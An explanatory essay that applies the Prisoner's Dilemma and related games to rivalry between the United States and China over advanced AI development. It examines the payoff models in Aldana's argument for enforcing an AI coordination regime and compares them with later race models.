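# Negotiated cooperation between rival AI developers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the problem of enforcement

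## What is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and how can it describe rival AI developers?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It is the standard model of how parties with a common interest can fail to act on it. Scholars of international security have applied it to arms races, and writers on AI policy now apply it to states that compete to build advanced AI. Each state may fear that a race will produce a system nobody can control, and so want an agreement that both slow down. But each may also hope to gain a lasting advantage by pressing on while the other holds back, which gives it a reason to break that agreement.

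Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on military strategy, are usually credited with the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing. So both confess, and both serve more time than if both had stayed silent.

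### Four outcomes and one equilibrium

In the AI version, the players are states that build advanced AI or have authority over the companies that do, today mainly the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields) and pausing. It justifies using only two players, though real diplomacy has more, by arguing that very few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

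Each state has two choices. It can cooperate, which here means keeping to an AI cooperation regime: an agreement between rival developers to limit or coordinate development, with the bodies and procedures that run it. Or it can defect, which means not doing what the regime requires. That makes four outcomes, and game theorists give one player's payoffs from them four letters:

- T, the "temptation", is the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates.
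- R, the "reward", is the payoff when both cooperate.
- P, the "punishment", is the payoff when both defect.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", is the payoff from cooperating while the other defects.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S for each player. If the rival cooperates, defecting yields T and cooperating yields only R. If the rival defects, defecting yields P and cooperating yields only S. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, meaning that it is the best action whatever the other player does.

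In a single play of the game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If both players cooperate, either can move from R up to T by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can move from S up to P by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from P to S. Mutual defection gives each player P, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each R, which is higher.

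The argument holds even without error or misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. The argument requires only that each country rank its own four outcomes in that order, so there is no need to compare one country's welfare with the other's.

Both sides can end up defecting even when only one of them has these preferences. Suppose country A ranks the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while country B would keep any agreement that A kept (for B, R > T) but would rather race than fall behind alone (P > S). If B knows A's ranking and expects A to act on it, B expects A to defect and therefore defects too.

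### A worked example

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the four payoffs for a pause in frontier AI (the most capable systems) from more basic quantities. A state's payoff is the value of what it holds if there is no catastrophe, multiplied by the probability of no catastrophe, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control, roughly the upper hand over the rival, is worth a further 4. A state that advances alone gets all the control. If both pause or both advance, each gets half, worth 2.

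A catastrophe destroys all of this for both states. Its probability is 0.1 if neither advances, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do. Advancing costs a state 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. Write Y for the value of survival, Z for the value of control, p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the chance of catastrophe when none, one or both advance, c for the cost of advancing and d for the cost of pausing. Then:

- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
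- R = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

With country A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A defects** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These values are assumptions. Gan states that the figures for survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the other national values illustrative. The example is useful for tracing how a change in one quantity affects the rest, but it does not estimate how dangerous a real race would be.

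Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race. Of that, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money not spent on development. Mutual restraint also gives the highest combined payoff, at 5.0, compared with 3.8 if one state defects and 2.0 if both do. Some definitions of the game include a similar condition (R must be at least the average of T and S), which rules out cases where the players would gain by taking turns exploiting each other.

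Each state has two motives to break the agreement that would give both of them 2.5. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) calls them greed and fear, using the words only for differences between payoffs, not for anyone's psychology. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a rival that keeps its word, here 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. Fear is P − S, the loss from keeping one's word when the rival does not, here 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, appealed to fear when it warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

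When drafting an agreement, it matters whether a state would defect out of fear or greed. A state that would defect only out of fear will comply once it is confident that its rival complies. For a state motivated by greed, the same confidence makes defection attractive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, both fear and greed are present, so removing one still leaves a reason to defect.

In classical theory, the size of either motive does not matter as long as the order of payoffs stays the same. Experiments suggest that people respond to size, but Kitts and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. Several studies found that greed was the stronger obstacle to cooperation, while others found that either motive can undermine it. Kitts and colleagues were unwilling to assume that results about individuals carry over to companies, and there is no better reason to assume that they carry over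 to governments.

### The other games an AI race could be

Changing the order of the payoffs makes a different game. Four games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma come up often in writing about AI races. Some authors call the Stag Hunt a "trust dilemma", and Chicken is also called Snowdrift.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Greed? | Fear? | An AI race of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | yes | yes | Both states prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each would advance whatever the other did. |
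| Stag Hunt | R > T, R > P, P > S | no | yes | Winning a race is worse than a joint pause, so each state pauses if it is confident enough that the other will. |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | yes | no | A two-sided race is the worst outcome of all, so each state would yield to a determined rival but hopes the rival yields first. |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | yes | yes | Both states prefer an open race to a joint limit, so neither wants an agreement. |
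| Harmony | R > T, S > P | no | no | Advancing looks so dangerous or so unrewarding that each state would pause even if the other raced. |

(In passing, Kitts and colleagues describe the Stag Hunt as the game without fear and Snowdrift as the game without greed. Their own definitions give the reverse, as in the table.)

Deadlock is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is dominant in both, and an observer would see the same race. But mutual cooperation is better for both developers than mutual defection (R > P) only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in Deadlock an agreement would have no mutual gain to protect. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* includes R > P in its definition of a social dilemma, which excludes Deadlock.

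Published models of AI races disagree about which game describes them, largely because they assume different payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts strategic scenarios to AI systems, matches capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship to Chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models the race itself as a Stag Hunt. It assigns 5 to each state if neither races, 3 to a state that races alone, 0 to the state left behind, and a value between 0 and 3 to each if both race. It argues that racing carries substantial risks even for the winner, which makes the payoff for racing alone (T) lower than the payoff for mutual restraint (R).

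*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. A state that pauses alone always loses security, so racing is dominant. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and without one a joint pause is better than a joint race only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state gives more weight to its rival's capability than to its own. If ψ is below 1, the game is a Deadlock, and states can prefer a joint pause only because of safety risks outside the formula.

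Whether a race is a Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on whether one counts the payoffs over a single round or the whole race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round has T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This makes the round a Deadlock, in which two players who cut corners both do better than two who play safe. Over a whole race, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never play safe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, the safe pair expects more, and the race as a whole is a dilemma even though each round is a Deadlock.

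Gan's formulas can produce most of these games with small changes to the inputs. When the value of control is 4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only that value changes, to between 2 and about 2.7, joining a race no longer recovers enough to justify the added danger and expense, so fear disappears and the game is Chicken. Below 2, greed disappears as well, which leaves Harmony. If control stays at 4 but the chance of catastrophe when one state advances alone rises from 0.2 to 0.35, T falls to 2.45, just under R, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Two governments could agree on nearly every fact about AI and still be playing different games because they differ on how much control is worth or how risky a solo advance would be.

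The formulas cannot produce Deadlock, in which P exceeds R. They give a state the same share of control in a race as under an agreement, and they make a race costlier and more dangerous, so R always exceeds P. They therefore don't fit a state that expects to win an open race but expects a treaty to hold it to parity.

Roussel and colleagues vary the inputs more systematically. The result in their model depends mostly on how much a state thinks it would lose from uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the prize for winning safely. If that loss looks small, a race is the only stable outcome. The region where this happens includes the Prisoner's Dilemma but is wider than it, and is the largest region when the rivals are nearly level. If the loss looks large enough, both states pause whatever the other does. Between these two regions, the model produces either a Stag Hunt or a lopsided game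 in which the leading state pauses out of caution and the trailing state races to overtake it. The lopsided game matches no row of the table because the two states rank the outcomes differently.

### Refusing, leaving and cheating

"Defect" (D) covers three different acts. A state can refuse to join the regime, join and later leave openly, or stay in and covertly keep developing AI while the other side complies (a secret advance).

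In Gan's game, one state proposes terms and the other accepts or declines. If it declines, both race and each gets P, or 1.0, rather than T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player may sit out for a payoff between P and R. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player would rather sit out. A state that declines an AI agreement has no comparable way to sit out as long as its rival keeps developing.

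A state that openly leaves the agreement alerts its rival, which can then restart its own programme. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the rival will restart, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. The state that left then also gets 1.0, unless its head start is already long enough to settle the contest.

A state that advances secretly can gain the full 3.2, because its rival doesn't know to respond. If the rival finds out in time and restarts, both are back at 1.0. Most of the temptation to defect is therefore to sign the agreement and then break it secretly. A state that plans to cheat gains more by signing than by refusing, because signing gets the rival to stop, so the rival learns little about a state's intentions from its signature.

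## What exactly does the argument for enforcement claim?

An agreement seems to need enforcement if a state can gain by signing it and then secretly breaking it. Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) used this reasoning to advise where to put resources. Aldana wrote the essay as a Yale undergraduate, and it earned an honourable mention in a student prize that drew over 100 submissions, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Announcing the 2018 Acheson Prize Winners* (2018). It also won $3,000 in a contest for ideas about AI races, although GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* reports that the judges found no complete and robust solution among the 59 entries.

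The essay is a student's first attempt at a theory and carries no special authority. But Aldana states the case for enforcement explicitly and includes a payoff model, so readers can check each step of the reasoning.

Aldana asks whether the United States and China would keep to an "AI Coordination Regime" that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards. The answer depends on which of four games they are playing: a Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock, Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Aldana discusses what to do in some of these cases, and the argument for enforcement concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma.

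### The argument in steps

The argument takes up only two sentences of the essay. Written out, it runs:

1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, continuing coordination through negotiation is "somewhat promising".
2. Without an effective way to ensure and enforce cooperation, a party that cooperates runs the risk that its rival will defect.
3. Resources can reduce this risk, and they do more good there than in other uses. (Aldana does not state this premise, but the conclusion needs it.)
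4. Therefore, if both parties probably see themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they decide whether to agree, "strategic resources should be especially allocated to addressing this vulnerability".

Aldana's conclusion is conditional on the United States and China perceiving a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aldana does not claim that they are in one, or that they think they are. Someone who believes that the two governments see a Stag Hunt can accept every step of the argument and still put the resources elsewhere. Later writers disagree about which game the countries are in. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between them, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Neither position settles whether Aldana's condition is met, because that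 depends on what the governments perceive.

The condition also requires *both* parties to see a Prisoner's Dilemma. That may be stricter than necessary, since one state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences is enough to make a more trusting rival defect too.

The word "especially" makes the conclusion a comparison, and Aldana mentions that the same resources could go toward persuading the public or political elites that AI might be catastrophic, or toward finding ways to guarantee each side its share of the benefits. The essay contains no estimate of what any of these efforts would require or achieve.

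"Addressing this vulnerability" covers both inspections that reveal a secret advance and penalties for the state caught making one. Aldana's phrase "ensure and enforce" does not distinguish between them, although inspection without any consequence does not change the payoff of defecting.

### The payoff model

Aldana builds each state's payoffs from its own beliefs about benefits and harms. The essay's notation is long, but three quantities are enough to reproduce it. For state A:

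- **V, the value of the regime**, is the chance that the regime produces beneficial AI, times the benefit to A, times A's share of it, minus the chance that the regime produces harmful AI times the harm to A.
- **N, the net value of A's own outside programme**, is the chance that this programme produces beneficial AI times the benefit, minus the chance that it produces harmful AI times the harm.
- **H, the harm A expects from its rival's outside programme**, is the chance that the rival produces harmful AI times the harm to A.

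The four outcomes are then:

| Outcome for A | Payoff letter | Aldana's formula |
|---|---|---|
| A defects alone | T | V + N |
| Both cooperate | R | V |
| Both defect | P | N − H |
| A cooperates alone | S | V − H |

A state that defects alone keeps its full share of the regime's benefits and also gains whatever its outside programme brings. The state it has cheated also keeps its share, minus the harm it expects from the rival's programme. If both defect, the regime's benefits disappear, and each state has only the gains from its own programme, minus the harm it expects from the other's.

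Comparing A's payoffs shows which game results. Aldana does not derive these ranges, but they follow from the formulas. If the rival cooperates, defecting changes A's payoff by (V + N) − V, which is N. If the rival defects, defecting changes it by (N − H) − (V − H), which is N − V. A prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection when V > N − H, which means N < V + H.

Suppose that V is positive, so that the regime is worth having, and that H is positive too. The value of N then determines the game:

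- If N is negative, the game is Harmony. The outside programme does its owner more harm than good, so neither state wants one.
- If 0 < N < V, the game is Chicken. A state gains by defecting alone, but would rather keep the regime's benefits than join a race.
- If V < N < V + H, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If N > V + H, the game is Deadlock. The outside programme is worth so much that a state prefers a race, even with the rival's harm included.

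H cancels out of both comparisons that bear on whether to defect, so a government that becomes more afraid of its rival's programme has more to gain from an agreement but is just as tempted to break it. The extra fear widens the range of N in which the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because H is the width of that range. Enforcement is useful within the range because both sides want the agreement but neither would keep it without enforcement.

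The ranges also set a minimum strength for enforcement. A regime that only expelled a cheat and withdrew its benefits would not deter anyone, because the cheat would lose V but keep N, which is larger in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival also restarted its own programme, the cheat would end up with N − H, which is less than V. That threat would be enough, provided the restart came before the cheat had gained anything.

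### Checking the printed examples

Aldana illustrates each game with a table of numerical payoffs. Three of a player's four payoffs determine V, N and H, and the fourth provides a check on whether the table follows the formulas. The last column below gives the game that the formulas imply, which sometimes differs from Aldana's label.

| Aldana's label | Player | V | N | H | V + H | Game by the formulas |
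|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | B | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | Deadlock |
| Deadlock | A and B | 3.125 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 5.225 | Deadlock |
| Chicken | A and B | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 | Chicken |
| Stag Hunt | A | 0.19 | −5.0 | 5.1 | 5.29 | Harmony |
| Stag Hunt | B | 2.71 | −0.2 | 10.2 | 12.91 | Harmony |

The Chicken and Deadlock examples are correct, except for an apparent misprint in the Deadlock example. It lists B's payoff for mutual cooperation as 1.25, although A's payoff from identical inputs is 3.125.

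The game labelled a "Stag Hunt" has the payoffs of Harmony. A gets 0.19 from cooperating with a cooperator and −4.81 from defecting against one. If B defects, A gets −4.91 from cooperating and −10.1 from defecting. So A should cooperate whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Aldana describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, which is true of these payoffs but not of a real Stag Hunt. There, as Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, cooperation is assured only if each player believes that the others will cooperate. The difference matters for policy because states in a Stag Hunt need reassurance about each other, while states in Harmony would cooperate without any intervention.

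In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, Aldana prints 2.6 as B's payoff when both states defect, but the formula gives 5.8 − 2.4, or 3.4. The discrepancy bears directly on the argument for enforcement because B gets 3.2 from mutual cooperation, so it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoff is 2.6 but in Deadlock if it is 3.4.

The printed figure seems at least as likely to be an arithmetic error as to be correct. It could be right if B expects a race to do 0.8 more harm than the formula counts. Aldana does assume that harmful AI is most likely when both states defect, because both then skimp on safety. But A's printed payoff of 2.4 includes no such extra harm, and in the other three examples each programme has the same chance of doing harm whether or not its rival defects.

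B's outside programme is worth 5.8, just above the 5.6 boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock. Below that boundary, B wants an agreement but would be tempted to break it. Above it, B would rather race, and a regime strong enough to make B comply would make it less willing to sign.

The terms of the agreement can move a state across this boundary. Aldana's model lets the parties divide the regime's benefits unequally, for example 60 percent to whichever state reaches AI first and 40 percent to the other. Suppose A and B value those benefits equally, and A gives B 0.3 from its own payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2.9 to A and 3.5 to B. By the formula, a race is worth 2.4 to A and 3.4 to B, so both now prefer the agreement and both are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this case, the negotiators have to settle the shares before there is an agreement that both states prefer to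 a race and that enforcement could protect.

A change in beliefs can also move a state across the boundary. In the Deadlock example, each state puts the chance that its own programme succeeds at 70 percent and the chance that it does harm at 30 percent. If each revised these to 61 and 39 percent, without changing its view of the rival or the regime, N would fall from 7.0 to 5.2, just under the boundary of 5.225, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

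Aldana suggests putting resources into persuading the public or elites of the catastrophic risk from AI, arguing that Stag Hunts are likely when the perceived harm greatly exceeds the perceived benefit. In the Deadlock example, the harm from a bad outcome is 7 and the benefit from a good one is 13. Raising the harm alone turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma at about 12, and into a Stag Hunt only at about 30. Between those points, each government would be worried enough to want an agreement but still tempted to break it. If the real payoffs are similar, a campaign that only partly succeeds would create the need for enforcement.

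Even at 30, the result is an odd Stag Hunt. In this example the regime has a 25 percent chance of producing harmful AI, so by then its value is negative, and the states keep to it only because every alternative is worse. The formulas can't produce a Stag Hunt in which the regime has positive value.

### A rival's success costs nothing in the model

The essay's payoffs can't produce a Prisoner's Dilemma because they leave out the loss a state would suffer if its rival got ahead. The essay's inputs include each state's estimate of the chance that its rival will develop beneficial AI, but none of the payoffs use that estimate. A state that cooperates while its rival defects loses H, the expected harm from *harmful* AI. Under these payoffs, if the rival's secret programme works perfectly, the cooperating state loses nothing.

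The examples go further and imply that a state is better off when the rival that cheats it is more competent, which few defence ministries would accept. In the inputs for Deadlock, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the chance that a programme does harm is always 1 minus the chance that it succeeds. H therefore falls as the rival appears more capable, which leaves the cheated state better off.

Let L be the missing loss, which a state suffers if it holds back while its rival advances. Including it changes S to V − H − L, so defecting against a defector improves a state's payoff when N > V − L, rather than only when N > V. The Chicken example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when L is above 3.1, and the mislabelled Stag Hunt becomes a real one when L is above 5.19 for A and 2.91 for B. Aldana's formulas therefore tend to understate how often fear of falling behind would make a state defect.

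Gan's example shows the same gap. Its values for T, R and S are 3.2, 2.5 and 0.6, so in Aldana's terms V is 2.5, N is 0.7 and H is 1.9. Aldana's formula would then make mutual defection worth 0.7 − 1.9 = −1.2, and the game would be Chicken. Gan's figure is 1.0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Aldana's model, a race destroys all the value that mutual cooperation had. In Gan's, two racing states still have a 60 percent chance of surviving with half the strategic control each, so a race is less bad than in Aldana's model, and holding back alone is worse than racing.

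The argument for enforcement depends on the payoff order T > R > P > S, not on Aldana's particular formulas, and it may be stronger without them. Other models derive the same order in different ways.

### What the essay takes from the study of arms races

The idea of matching the strategy to the game comes from political science. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985), published in *World Politics*, compared three ways a state might slow an arms race with a rival, using examples from 19th- and 20th-century races that did not end in war.

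A state can act unilaterally, changing its own forces without waiting for the other state. It can also use tacit bargaining, which *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines as an attempt to influence another state's choices through behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. For instance, a state at war might hold back its chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same. Finally, it can negotiate through formal arms talks.

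Aldana concludes from the article that the game behind an arms race can greatly affect whether a strategy works, and that trying every strategy at once is a poor choice or even impossible. These conclusions support the general form of Aldana's advice, which is to find out which game the parties are playing and then concentrate resources. They do not by themselves show that enforcement is the best use of resources in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

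Aldana also recommends one unilateral measure for that game. A state could signal that it is not trying to build up its military strength, perhaps by banning the development of AI weapons at home, and so reduce what its rival expects to gain from developing AI. The payoff model does not produce this effect, because A's restraint does not change the value of B's outside programme. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, B's best reply to a restrained rival is to defect.

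Downs and colleagues were also cautious about unilateral measures. They considered a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival then needs about 10 percent more weapons for any given military effect, so it has to pay about 10 percent more. If the higher price reduces the amount of effect it wants by 10 percent, it builds as many weapons as before. If it is less sensitive to price, it builds more. A well-meant defensive step can therefore speed up a race or slow it down, depending on how much the rival's demand for military power responds to price.

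The 1985 article by Downs and colleagues examined four sources of uncertainty: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Aldana leaves these out, though they matter more than what the essay keeps, and assumes that both actors have perfect information about each other's preferences and behaviour. Under that assumption, neither actor could advance in secret, and a state that preferred a race could not pass itself off as wanting a pause, so the regime would need penalties but no inspectors. Yet when Aldana explains why a Prisoner's Dilemma is dangerous, the example is a state that covertly continues or increases arms production under a treaty. The model therefore excludes the situation in which the risk in the second step of the argument is most serious.

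Downs and colleagues also treated an arms race as a sequence of plays. They wrote that if a state can respond to its opponent's move within a week, the analyst should model the race as one game a week. Aldana's payoffs describe a single play, in which talks alone give neither side a reason to keep its word. The payoff tables therefore don't support the claim that continuing negotiation is "somewhat promising." The claim could be true if the states expect to deal with each other again, but Aldana does not model that case.

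Downs and colleagues analysed each state's preferences separately, then combined them into games. They used "Prisoners' Dilemma" to name a single state's ranking of the outcomes. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* explains that this is useful because each participant in an arms race may have different preferences, and so may be playing a different game. Aldana's four models give both states the same ranking, and the advice about enforcement covers only the case where both have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. But by the essay's own formulas, the example meant to illustrate that case gives one state Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and the other Deadlock preferences.

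### The limits that Aldana states

Aldana calls the work a simple theory, meant to prompt further research, and lists several limits. The model has two players, but another country could enter the contest and complicate any agreement. It also leaves out repeated play, differing degrees of information, and the effects of economic policy, ideology and domestic political institutions on diplomacy.

Aldana also concedes that even a government probably could not put numbers on its own view of its capacity, the risks or the size of the benefits, but still thinks such estimates are worth attempting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, however, a difference of 0.2 in the value of one state's programme decides whether that state wants an agreement at all. An adviser who followed the argument would have to judge this correctly for two governments.

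## Do the United States and China see a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Aldana's advice to put resources into enforcement applies only if both governments think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Outsiders cannot observe what governments think, so most analysts argue instead about which game the race really is. Their answers depend largely on how dangerous they think racing is, and the running example shows why that danger matters.

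### How perceived danger changes the game

In Gan's example, a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 if one state races and 0.4 if both do. Suppose it then finds evidence that even a state racing alone would struggle to control what it built, and raises its estimate for one state racing to 0.4. The payoff from racing alone (T) falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, below the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The payoff from holding back alone (S) also falls, to 0.4.

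How much trust a Stag Hunt requires depends on the payoffs. Let q be how likely a state thinks its rival is to cooperate. Cooperating gains R − T if the rival cooperates and loses P − S if the rival defects, so it pays when

q ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With the new figures, P − S is 0.6 and R − T is 0.3, so the government should cooperate if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will. If it puts both racing risks at 0.5, the threshold drops to one-third. The table shows these cases and two others.

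| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag Hunt | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Stag Hunt | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Harmony | None |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken | More confidence makes racing more attractive |

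In the last row, only the risk of a two-sided race has risen. Once that risk passes about 0.53, joining a race is worse than letting the rival win, and the game becomes Chicken. A state in that position should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 78 percent likely to race. If it learns that the rival is inclined to hold back, it should race.

Warnings about AI can therefore have opposite effects depending on their subject. A warning that the technology itself is hard to control lowers the payoff from racing alone and moves the game towards a Stag Hunt. A warning that competition makes developers careless mostly lowers the payoff from a two-sided race. Governments that believe only the second warning will want to avoid a race, but each will want the other to give way.

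A simpler calculation shows that even a small risk of catastrophe can remove the temptation to cheat. Let a joint pause be worth 0, winning safely be worth W, and a catastrophe be worth −D. If p is the chance that whoever builds the system causes a catastrophe, racing alone is worse than a joint pause when p is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 20 percent. If it is 19 times as bad, p only has to be above 5 percent. For a leader who values winning as much as avoiding catastrophe, p would have to be above 50 percent.

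The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in that formula, so a government that dreads falling behind can still be in a Stag Hunt. But the greater that harm, the more confident it needs to be that the other state will cooperate. If W = 1, D = 4 and p = 0.3, and two racing states are equally likely to win, each needs to be 58 percent confident of the other's cooperation when the harm from losing is 1, and 74 percent confident when it is 3.

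### The argument for a Stag Hunt

The usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that the same assumptions should lead a government to see a Stag Hunt.

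A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the AI project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat great powers would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Such a system would probably have to improve too quickly for control methods to keep up. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. These risks make winning worth less, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer mutual restraint.

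They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (The table in their paper matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives a different game, Harmony.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance, about 11 percent, that its rival will. They therefore think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, and they see little need for enforcement.

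But another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back too.

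That example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If these brought the total risk of racing to 50 percent, the United States would need only 50 percent confidence. The quality of verification a government needs therefore depends on how large it thinks the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. But that gap is 1.5 in both of the first two rows of the table above, and one game is a Prisoner's Dilemma while the other is a Stag Hunt because the payoff from racing alone differs.

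Their argument also applies only to governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive. They write that the dominant view in US politics in late 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, and they distinguish this goal from a race to superintelligence. A government that expects AI to spread gradually through its economy and armed forces may think a lead is valuable and see little danger in pursuing it.

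Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They say that a race is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models differ on both points, because a company can refuse to serve users in another country, and one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. Babic and Wong associate goods of this kind with the Stag Hunt, where the "stag" includes commercial gains and the prevention of dangerous mistakes.

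This argument works better for trade in AI products than for strategic control, because two countries can run the same model but cannot both have a military advantage over each other. Babic and Wong also give no payoffs. They make a good case that both countries gain from working together (R > P), but this is also true in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To show that the game is a Stag Hunt, they would need to show that neither country could do better by exploiting the other's cooperation than by cooperating too (R > T). Their example of a race, two teenagers driving towards a cliff in a 1955 film, is a game of Chicken, so ruling it out does not rule out a Prisoner's Dilemma.

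### The argument for a Prisoner's Dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), does not conclude that the race must be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. In the report's basic model, two identical countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

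Three quantities determine the game. Let g be how much more a country gains from being first than from being second. Let x be the chance, below one-half, that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. Let k be the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × g > k

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not, before counting the shared harm. If g is 10 and x is 0.2, that gain is 3. When k is 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When k is 4, the game is a Stag Hunt, and the confidence each country needs is 3/4.

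Abraham and colleagues stress that in either game, a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to. They conclude that this pressure will last until the countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that both sides know the risks, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. If Washington privately decided that acceleration was too dangerous but thought Beijing disagreed, it would still accelerate.

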